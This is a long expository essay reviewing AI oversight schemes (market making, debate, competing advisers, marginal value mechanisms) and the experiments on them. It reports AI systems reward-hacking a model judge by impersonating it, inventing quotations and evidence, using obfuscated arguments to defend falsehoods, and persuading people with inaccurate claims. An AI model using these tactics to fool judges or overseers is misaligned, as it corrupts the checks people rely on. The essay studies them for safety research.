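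The dispute over myopia makes little difference to this example, which fails because the evidence does not fit in the transcript. A judge who sees ten coins, each worth half a head either way, must end between 495 and 505. No trader of any kind could bring that judge to 530, and M's task is to predict the judge. Hubinger's trader also wouldn't forgo the income. If M expected mostly tails, the trader would gain more by revealing heads, and vice versa. The two gains are equal only when heads and tails are equally likely, in which case M forecasts 500 and the trader earns 0.5 a round.

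The choice of trader matters more when all the coins do fit. Shah was less sure about this case, but suspected that the trader would learn to reveal nothing on some rounds, so that M could never settle. The calculation for the load-test certificate is more encouraging. The trader sometimes stays silent there too, but if it takes M as given, each spare round halves M's error. This assumes that the models reach a balance. In training, they might instead go in circles. M would learn to discount a type of lie, the trader would stop refuting it, and M would learn to believe it again.

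Shah talked about writing simple code to run the coin example. The later implementations don't settle the question. Holmes left out the training steps, and Gho and colleagues prompted already-trained models without updating the models based on what they earned. Their results can show how such models respond to arguments, but not what behavior the incentives would produce after millions of rounds of training.

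### The last argument and when to stop

Nobody can answer the last argument, so a trader that knows no more rounds will follow can invent the failed load test and earn the full 0.8, provided the judge believes it. M can't protect itself by not moving, because the judge will end at 0.1.

Adding rounds gives the judge more chances to see earlier lies refuted, but any exchange that ends has a last argument. The advantage of going last comes largely from knowing which argument is last. Suppose the loop has a 10 percent chance of ending after each argument, and M has to post its next price before the outcome is revealed. If the trader tells the lie, M should lower its price only from 0.9 to 0.82, because nine times out of ten there will be another round. In that round, the certificate would return the price to 0.9 and earn 0.08, while an irrelevant remark would earn nothing, so a myopic trader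 with no better argument would produce the certificate immediately. A random ending thus cuts the reward for the lie from 0.8 to 0.08, although the judge is still left with the lie one time in ten.

Hubinger intended the loop to stop when M's price stops changing. But if M has learned to account for the certificate in advance, the lie won't move its price much, so the loop ends and leaves the judge with an unanswered lie. Gho and colleagues require the last three prices to lie within 0.2 of one another, which would allow this even if M had only partly discounted the lie. For example, prices of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.75 would pass. If the judge then ended at 0.1, training would teach M to lower its price sharply in response to the lie again.

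A safer test would be to ask the judge for a provisional opinion after each argument and to stop only when that opinion is steady as well. An unanswered lie would then show up as a large gap between the judge's view and M's price. This would take much more of the judge's time, and it wouldn't help if the trader has persuaded the judge to stop reading.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh let their process run until the next copy expects to earn less by speaking than by staying silent. They warn against fixing the number of copies in advance, because the total reward isn't fixed and the copies could collude to maximize it. The possibility that another copy will arrive and disrupt the collusion is supposed to prevent this. Under their rule, a copy that could correct the record would earn something by doing so, whereas Hubinger's trader may stay silent simply because M has already allowed for the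 correction. Silence is therefore more informative under their rule than under Hubinger's, but it still shows only that this copy found nothing worth adding.

### Would several biased traders help?

So far, one trader has had to supply both the lies and the refutations. An alternative is to use several traders with different biases, so that each has a reason to expose what the others hide. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2026) gives conditions under which a person can get good advice from several AI advisers even though none of them shares the person's aims.

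They use the example of a doctor who consults medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Every model prefers better treatments but also prefers its sponsor's drug to be prescribed. Suppose that for a certain patient drug A has a benefit of 0.5 and drug B has a benefit of 0.6, and that each model adds 0.2 to the value of its sponsor's drug. Company A's model values the two drugs at 0.7 and 0.6, so it prefers the worse drug. Company B's model values them at 0.5 and 0.8, so if the doctor is about to prescribe A, it gains 0.3 by showing that B is better. The biases cancel when the two models' values are averaged, giving 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which is the patient's benefit plus a constant 0.1.

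The general assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes close to the user's. Write U_i(a, y) for the value that adviser i puts on the user taking action a when the true state of the world is y, and u(a, y) for the user's own value. There must be weights w_i, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Geometrically, the user's aims lie within a distance ε of the "convex hull" of the advisers' aims, which is the region that their weighted averages fill, after a shift by the constant.

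Under this assumption, Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with one perfectly aligned adviser. In the proof, one adviser switches to the behaviour that is best for the user. The result has to be the same whichever adviser switches, which is true if the switch lets the user learn her best action. Since the advisers are in equilibrium, none of them gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their values doesn't rise. That average is nearly the user's own value plus a constant, so the switch can't help her by more than 2ε, and she must already have been doing nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser.

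Hubinger's traders don't meet the assumption. Copies of Adv all have the same reward, so averaging over more of them changes nothing. Rewarding one trader for raising the price and another for lowering it resembles debate, but it doesn't help either. Neither trader's aim depends on whether the claim is true, so no average of their aims does. If a right verdict is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0, every weighted average of the two traders' aims differs from the user's by at least 0.5 in some case. The theorem then guarantees only that the user loses at most 1, which is the most the user could lose anyway. The drug companies' models are useful because each one's aims partly include the patient's welfare. To build traders like that, a developer would have to reward them partly for accuracy, and the scheme exists because developers often can't measure accuracy.

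Opposed advisers may still reveal the truth for other reasons. Collina and colleagues cite work by Ravindran and Cui in which advisers with exactly opposite interests disclose everything. In ordinary decisions, that result holds only if the user has a different best action for every possible state of the world, which is not true of someone who must choose between opening and closing a bridge.

The main theorem also assumes that the user knows in advance how each adviser will respond in any conversation, and that she draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues relax this in a second result, where the user just reports her current estimates and chooses imperfectly. In a third, she tries all the advisers and then uses only the best one, and competition to be chosen forces them to be helpful. But she has to know how well she would do with each adviser, which is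 hard to find out when nobody can check the answers.

Their experiments test whether biases cancel in practice. A language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, representing the human's values, and then under up to 100 rewordings of it, representing imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted average of the reworded versions matched the original substantially better than any single version did. The same pattern held for film ratings and for people's answers to opinion polls. The rewordings are an easy test of the idea, because their errors are scattered around the right target. If all the advisers learned the same mistake from the same training data, averaging would preserve it. The polling data are a better test, since the people and language models really held different opinions, but matching someone's opinions is not evidence that an adviser will disclose an awkward fact.

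More traders can even make matters worse. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that if hiding or falsifying information is costly, then under some conditions each party reveals more when the others do. If disclosing information is costly, each reveals less when the others reveal more, and the listener can end up worse off with an additional informant. If two traders know about the survey and explaining it takes effort, each may leave the job to the other.

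## How often are judges and market makers argued out of a true answer?

If judges accept good refutations, a lie should stop benefiting the trader once the market maker has learned to expect the refutation. Only experiments can show how often judges do. In the main experiment on market making, the trader was told not to invent anything, so most of the evidence about misleading arguments comes from studies of debate and persuasion.

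### Market making with a cooperative trader

Holmes acknowledged that the 2024 toy version was not enough to evaluate the scheme. Gho and colleagues measured accuracy by testing 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of questions with known answers. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains moral dilemmas from online forums. The other two sets come from a collection called ETHICS and cover basic moral intuitions ("commonsense") and fairness ("justice").

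M began each run by giving a claim, its reasons and a price. The trader replied with a one-sentence argument, and M judged again, until the price settled or M had given ten judgments. The researchers then compared the accuracy of M's last answers with that of its first ones. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS commonsense | ETHICS justice |
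|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

(The paper prints −1.00 for the GPT models on ETHICS justice, but the figures it gives for the five models average −0.31.)

The largest gain was 20.08 points, for Qwen 14B on ETHICS justice. Outside the Qwen family, the largest was 16.96 points, for Llama 70B on TruthfulQA. That gain accounts for most of the Llama family's average on that test, since the other three Llama models gained only about one point on average. In 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test, M finished less accurate than it started. The largest loss was 3.46 points, for Llama 8B on ETHICS commonsense. Only two of the losses involved a Qwen model, so market making lowered accuracy in 20 of the 45 combinations from the other two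 families.

These figures don't show how often the trader talked M out of a right answer. Gho and colleagues report only the change in accuracy, which is the share of questions on which M corrected a wrong answer minus the share on which it gave up a right one. If M goes from 70 right answers out of 100 to 72, it may have corrected two and given up none, or corrected 20 and given up 18. A drop in accuracy does set a minimum, so Llama 8B must have given up a right answer on at least 3.46 percent of the ETHICS commonsense questions.

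It is also unclear how much the trader contributed to the gains. A model may correct some of its own mistakes just by reconsidering its answer several times, and the experiment has no comparison in which M does this without reading any arguments.

The trader had little reason to mislead. It was not trained, so it was never rewarded for moving the price, and it was prompted to argue "without making up information". Gho and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's resistance to adversarial behaviour "remains unexplored".

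They also report that market making reached an accuracy up to 8 points higher than debate. They don't describe how they ran the debates or break the comparison down by model, and they acknowledge that debate sometimes produced the larger relative gain. If debate gained more and still finished lower, it must have started lower, so some of the 8 points may come from the difference in starting accuracy.

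### How much better does a truthful advocate do than a liar?

Even a large gain in accuracy would not prove that market making can resist a dishonest trader. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) illustrates this with a scheme in which the judge believes whatever the AI says. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose which answer to defend on school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90 percent of the time. The judge would therefore be right equally often, although the scheme gives no protection against false claims. Gho and colleagues' trader could likewise have raised M's accuracy by being mostly honest.

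Sudhir and his co-authors propose measuring how much an AI gains by telling the truth. They have the same AI argue for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in another. Let p_T be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_F the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The "agent score difference" is

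log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability p_T = 0.8 and a lying one with probability p_F = 0.6, the score is the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities, about 0.29. A score of zero means that lying works as well as honesty. In their experiments, the researchers used a variant that can't become infinite, which simplifies to 2(p_T − p_F) and runs from −2 to 2.

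They tried this on 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and the advocates were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The scores were:

- 1.24 when the judge heard no argument
- 1.23 when it read one argument for one side
- 0.28 to 0.37 when it could question a lone advocate, an arrangement called consultancy
- 1.37 to 1.42 when it read a debate

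The judge on its own favoured the truth by about 0.62 in probability. Debate raised this to about 0.7, and a conversation with a lone advocate cut it to between 0.14 and 0.18. Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interacting with the advocate made the judge easier to manipulate. The instructions may also have contributed, because the lone advocate, but not the debaters, was told that its arguments didn't have to be correct. The researchers describe the experiment as small and demonstrative, and the problems were easy enough for a weak judge to do well without help.

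### Counting the people who change their minds

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) counted both the wrong answers that people corrected and the right answers that they gave up. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded research into them and then lost interest.

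The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept the responses of 507. Participants chose the statement they believed, read arguments written by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, one copy of the model argued for each statement, with three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which might be true or false, and the participant could ask it questions. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

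| Arguments heard | People | Right at first | Gave up a right answer | Wrong at first | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate | 80 | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |

Debate raised accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, a statistically significant gain. The lone advocate changed about as many minds for the worse as for the better, and accuracy fell from 51 to 49 percent. Yet the advocate raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger rise than debate produced.

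Eleven percent is probably too favourable to debate, since it rests on only four people who gave up a right answer. Two more groups read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. In one, 7 of the 66 people who were right at first gave up their answer, and in the other, 14 of 53 did. Across all three groups (324 people), 25 of the 157 who started out right changed to the wrong answer (16 percent), and 58 of the 167 who started out wrong changed to the right one (35 percent).

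So true statements won people over about twice as often as false ones. Even with that advantage, a debate can make a judge less accurate if the judge is usually right to begin with. Suppose the same rates applied to a judge who was right on 90 questions out of 100. That judge would give up about 14 right answers and correct three or four wrong ones, finishing with about 79 right. At these rates, reading a debate helps only judges who start below about 69 percent accuracy. People who know a subject well presumably hold on to their right answers more firmly, so the real threshold is likely to be higher.

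Prior beliefs limited how much debate could achieve. Some participants started with a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the main debate group, their accuracy rose from 20 to only 44 percent. Even when participants reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, about a quarter of their debate judgments were wrong.

The researchers wrote all the false statements, which were meant to be tempting, and did not have experts check them. The debaters also had to defend whichever side they were assigned. A trader that could choose its questions and its direction might find weaknesses that these debates did not reveal.

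### When the judge is a model

Market making needs a judgment for every training question, which makes it tempting to use a model as the judge. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to eight models weaker than Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were mixed:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
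| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma's loss means the debates changed at least a third of its right answers to wrong ones and left it slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The other two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, also lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a lone advocate, and its accuracy fell from 84 to 77 percent.

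Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. These models had probably seen most of the facts in training, so the debates could give them little new information but could mislead them on many questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief about the topic. Debate strengthened whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was assigned. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent when the belief was true and fell from 13 to 8 percent when it was false. A single advocate weakened both beliefs, and accuracy fell from 92 to 75 percent with the true belief and rose from 11 to 21 percent with the false one. Some of this may be instruction-following, since the researchers told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but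 also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied why some model judges benefit from debate and others don't. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The same model then acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the solver defend its own work with no critic.

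The judges were scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. The critic raised this score by between 7 and 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, it did so mostly by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 points. Judges rejected correct solutions about as often as they did without the critic, so it did not raise the score by talking them out of true answers.

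The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. One judge that didn't benefit, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 percent, because the judge treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal updated in June 2026, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

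The critics in this study could say what they believed. The judges that benefited scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that they largely adopted its verdicts. This is useful when the critic is trying to be right, but it would make a judge easy to exploit if the critic were trying to move the judge as far as possible.

### When the persuader learns from its successes

In the experiments so far, the arguers were ordinary models following a prompt, whereas Hubinger's trader is rewarded in training for every argument that works. Early attempts to train debaters this way did not make judges noticeably more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

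*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on difficult maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They kept the correct answers out of training and used them to measure the results. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which earned whatever the solver lost.

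Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy started to fall. The solver learned to claim authority, to declare the problem flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained these impersonations. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

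With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they were at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent in the baseline and 77.3 percent for a solver trained on the correct answers. It then stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability the more important result, because on questions nobody can check, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

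The critic could also talk the judge out of correct solutions. In early runs, its critiques kept getting longer until it won on almost every problem. The solver got just under two thirds of problems right at the start of training, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions. They also cite a similar experiment by another team, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the solver became more accurate.

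When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and making it answer in fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution and falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question. The weakened judge was easily swayed, and letting the solver reply made its verdicts more reliable. The reply made no difference with the ordinary judge. Elasky and colleagues also found no benefit from further rounds after the critic's opening statement, but their critics hadn't learned to bluff.

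The experiment also casts doubt on instructions as a safeguard. Some critics were instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws, while others were instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, both kinds of critic attacked nearly everything and quibbled over the wording of problems. The trader in Gho and colleagues' experiment was similarly instructed not to make things up. If developers trained it with rewards based on how far it moved the price, it would have the same reason to stop complying.

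### Do persuasive arguments tend to be false?

A trader rewarded for persuasion could still stick to the truth if true arguments were the most persuasive ones. The best evidence on this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, and in most cases the model tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and after the conversation. A model with web search then checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

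Offering plenty of facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight tactics the researchers tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also made the models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with this tactic and 78 percent with the others. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent in one study and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

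One of their methods closely resembles how Hubinger's trader tries out drafts on M. A second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the participant's opinion, and the system sent the one predicted to shift it most. For the Llama models, this selection made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for less accurate replies.

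But persuasiveness seems to have depended on how many claims the model made, not on how many were false. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. Models that made more claims also made more mistakes.

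The distinction may not help a judge much. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training produced 22.1 claims, of which 29.7 percent, or six to seven, were inaccurate. The judge would have to find these among about 15 true ones.

Political opinions are mostly not right or wrong, so the study can't show how many people gave up a true belief. The model also faced no opponent who replied to it, as it would in a debate. The results suggest that a trader rewarded for moving the market maker's prediction would gradually say more and check less, even if lies gave it no special advantage.

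### Which judges, and on which questions?

Truth has had an advantage in experiments where the judge heard both sides and could check at least some of what they said. The early debate experiments created these conditions deliberately. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a set-up in which debaters argued about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read, and could show the judge certified quotations from it. Carro and colleagues recount that debate did better than a lone advocate in experiments of this type in 2023 and 2024. But when a 2024 study let judges see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. In maths and programming, a critic can also help the judge check a claim by pointing to a particular step or supplying an input that makes a program fail.

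There is much less evidence on claims that a judge can't test. The closest examples are the science statements in Carro and colleagues' study, because participants had agreed not to look anything up. People moved towards the truth after a debate, although about one in six of those who were right at first changed to the wrong answer. Small models did worse than people, and results for the stronger models varied. When only one advocate argued, people's accuracy didn't improve and Claude Sonnet 4's fell.

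Knowing the truth is also not enough to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the correct answers to the maths problems. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. Refutation works only if someone who knows that a claim is false can convince the judge that it is.

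Using several model judges doesn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debates, after instructing some copies to hold a true belief and others a false one. Copies in the minority switched from the true belief to the false one 26 percent of the time, but from the false belief to the true one only 18 percent of the time. When the panels contained different models with different personas, these rates were 19 and 26 percent. This reversal could be due to chance in panels of three, but it was clearer in panels of seven. If similarity between judges is the problem, a market maker that is a copy of its trader may share the blind spots that make a false argument convincing.

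Market making falls between a lone advocate and a debate. The same trader writes every argument, but it can profit from rebutting its own earlier ones, so M may see the other side in a later round. Based on the human figures, that could be the difference between losing 44 percent of right answers and losing 16 percent. To find out, researchers would have to train a trader on price movements, have it argue about questions that M already answers correctly, and count how many of those answers M keeps. Gho and colleagues' experiment did not include this test.

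## What happens when a falsehood costs less to state than to refute?

A trader can claim in one sentence that a bridge failed a load test. Showing that the claim is false may take pages of records, which somebody has to find, explain and get the judge to read. If this takes more effort than the right answer is worth, nobody may ever present the refutation, even if the AI knows it and the judge would accept it.

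Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's marginal value mechanism includes a penalty on each contribution for the effort of making it. They show when the threat of refutation keeps an AI honest, and when replying takes so much effort that the falsehood prevails.

### Paying for better decisions

Under this mechanism, copies of an AI take turns adding information, and a human pays each copy at the end for how much it improved her decision. The decision can be any choice, such as whether an engineer leaves a cracked bridge alone, repairs it or replaces it. If a_n is the choice she would make after the nth contribution, that contribution is worth

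U(a_n) − U(a_{n−1}) − p_n,

where U(a) is how well choice a would turn out and p_n is the price of the contribution, such as the time it takes to read. The engineer can't know U for certain, so each copy's reward is her final estimate of this value.

Suppose she starts out planning to leave the bridge alone. One copy reports a crack, so she decides to replace the bridge. The next copy reports that the crack is shallow, so she decides to repair it. Knowing both facts, she values leaving the bridge alone at 2, replacing it at 1 and repairing it at 5. Ignoring prices, the first copy earns −1 and the second earns 4. The rewards add up to 3, which is the improvement from her original choice to her final one. Extra reversals can't increase this total, whereas Hubinger's scheme rewards each reversal.

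### An argument nobody can profitably extend

A contribution "extends" what came before if it seems worth its price to somebody who has just read it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call an argument inextensible if every extension of it can be answered by a further extension, and the three together are again inextensible. Writing [x] for "x is inextensible", the condition on an opening argument x₁ is:

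for every x₂ that extends x₁, there is an x₃ that extends (x₁, x₂) such that [x₁, x₂, x₃].

The definition is recursive, so it expands into a chain of moves and countermoves. For every second move there is a third, for every fourth a fifth, and so on until the critic has nothing left to add. An argument that nothing extends is inextensible without any further moves. A winning position in chess has the same structure, since the winner needs an answer to every move the opponent could make.

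Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh then describe the mechanism's subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each copy does the best it can at every point, whatever the earlier copies have said. Under their theorem, the first copy gives the inextensible argument that seems most valuable to the human when she has read nothing else, and every later copy stays silent.

The proof works backwards. A copy that stays silent earns zero, so a copy speaks only if it expects to earn at least zero in the final valuation. If the opening argument is inextensible, the next copy knows that someone would answer whatever it said and leave it with a loss, so it says nothing. Every later copy stays silent for the same reason. Since no copy replies, the first copy's reward is the value of its argument alone, and it chooses the argument that maximises this value.

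The published proof only briefly explains why the first copy would avoid an argument that someone else can extend. The reward formula gives it a reason to, because if a later copy could profitably add something, the first copy could include it from the start and collect both rewards. This is why a copy in the earlier cracked bridge example did better by mentioning both the crack and the reassuring survey.

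### A true argument that nobody makes

The theorem doesn't guarantee the best information the AI has. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show this with an abstract example, which the following story illustrates. An engineer must decide whether to close a bridge, and the right choice is worth 1 more than the wrong one. The AI knows three relevant facts: there is corrosion inside the bridge, a survey found the steel sound, and the survey looked at the wrong section. Together, these facts favour closing the bridge.

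| What the engineer has heard | Value of keeping it open | Value of closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Corrosion | 0 | 1 |
| Corrosion and survey | 1 | 0 |
| Corrosion, survey and the survey's mistake | 0 | 1 |

Mentioning the corrosion or the survey costs almost nothing, but demonstrating the survey's mistake costs 100. If one copy mentions the corrosion, the next can earn about 1 by mentioning the survey. A third copy could demonstrate the mistake, but it would spend 100 to gain 1, so it stays silent. The engineer therefore does the final valuation believing that the survey was right, and the first copy loses about 1. Any copy can predict this loss, so none mentions the corrosion and the bridge stays open.

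The misleading survey affects the outcome here even though nobody mentions it. An observer would see that the AI said nothing about the bridge, and might take that as a sign that there was nothing to worry about.

The outcome depends on how much the reply costs. If demonstrating the survey's mistake cost 0.5, a copy could earn 0.5 by doing so. Another copy would then lose about 1 by bringing up the survey, so it would stay silent, and the corrosion warning would stand. The possibility of the reply is enough to deter a copy from citing the misleading survey, so no copy would have to spend the 0.5.

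Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the expense of protecting a true argument from such attacks its "cost of defense". They hope to prove that the human never loses more than this by following the AI's equilibrium advice, compared with the best information the AI could have given. In symbols, the result would look like

E[U¹(x*) | K] ≥ max E[U¹(x) | K] − ℰ,

where K is everything the AI knows, U¹(x) is the value of opening with argument x, x* is the argument that the AI actually gives, and ℰ is some measure of the cost of defence. They have not proved such a bound or settled how to define ℰ for longer disputes. They suggest that the size of this shortfall could also serve as a way to compare oversight schemes.

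The bridge example shows why a bound of this kind is plausible. If choosing correctly were worth 1,000 instead of 1, a copy would gain 900 by paying for the reply, and the misleading survey would fail. The survey succeeds only when the decision is worth less than the reply costs, so the loss in an argument of this form stays below the cost of defence. But a guarantee of losing no more than 100 doesn't help someone with only 1 at stake, so the bound is useful only if defences cost little compared with what the decision is worth.

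### Buying information about information

The same paper has a second scheme, the Recursive Inspection Protocol, for markets where sellers already hold the information and can supply it cheaply. It starts from what economists call the buyer's inspection paradox, in which a buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, has a language model read the offers on the buyer's behalf and decide which to buy. The model can still overvalue a half-truth because it doesn't see the context that the offer leaves out.

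One remedy is to let the model return to the market and buy information about the offers, then about the offers of that information, down to some fixed depth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that this can fail if the model uses each purchase only for the decision immediately above it.

Their example is a buyer choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the best meal, rice is somewhat unhealthy, and raw legumes are toxic. Sellers offer her two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While she is deciding which to buy, another seller offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If she can use this last fact only to choose between the first two, she no longer has it when she chooses her meal. The best she can then do is buy the warning about legumes and eat rice.

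Under the Recursive Inspection Protocol, the language model keeps what it buys for every later decision. It first reads the offers at every level and decides which of the deepest ones to buy. It then discards what it declined, moves up a level, and repeats the process until it reaches the original decision. The buyer still knows about boiling when she chooses her meal, so she eats boiled legumes.

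Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well, after paying for information, with this protocol as with any other "admissible" one. A protocol is admissible if it never uses advice about a decision without buying it. They prove this by replacing the decisions in any other admissible protocol with the recursive ones, one level at a time, and showing that no replacement lowers the expected result.

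This optimality holds only in advance. In hindsight, the buyer would always have done better to make the same final choice without paying for the information that led to it. The protocol also takes the cost of defence as given. In the bridge example, the buyer's model would read the explanation of the survey's mistake and decline to buy it, because it costs 100 and improves the decision by 1. That would be sensible, but the buyer would keep a dangerous bridge open as a result.

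### Flaws that neither side can find

In the example of the misleading survey, the AI knew the reply and only had to spend the resources to give it. The problem is worse when nobody can find the reply. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate with people arguing about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

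They give a method in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the conditional is false because F is false, and if A is false, the first assertion is false. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using another uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and a judge who picks one to check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

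Another example uses RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test proves that the number has prime factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none, by asserting that there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one assertion must be false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one, round after round, could factor the number, which nobody knows a practical way to do.

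Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find and that a missing factor therefore proves little. The physics arguments worried them more, because the honest ones were long and fragile too. One honest argument had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step to side with the honest debater. In both kinds of argument, one side says the steps are probably all correct and the other says one of them probably isn't. A judge who distrusts every argument of this kind will reject true conclusions along with false ones.

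They concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong. In terms of the bridge example, defending the truth against an obfuscated argument takes an enormous amount of work, since the honest side would have to search the whole argument before it could reply.

### Estimating the error instead of finding it

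*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest side has to do. One AI, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true.

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives its probability. The prover earns a small initial reward to the extent that the two agree.
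2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the main claim, the prover gains by having predicted the direction of the difference, and loses by having got it backwards.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two repeat the process on it, for higher stakes.
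5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to the estimator's error.

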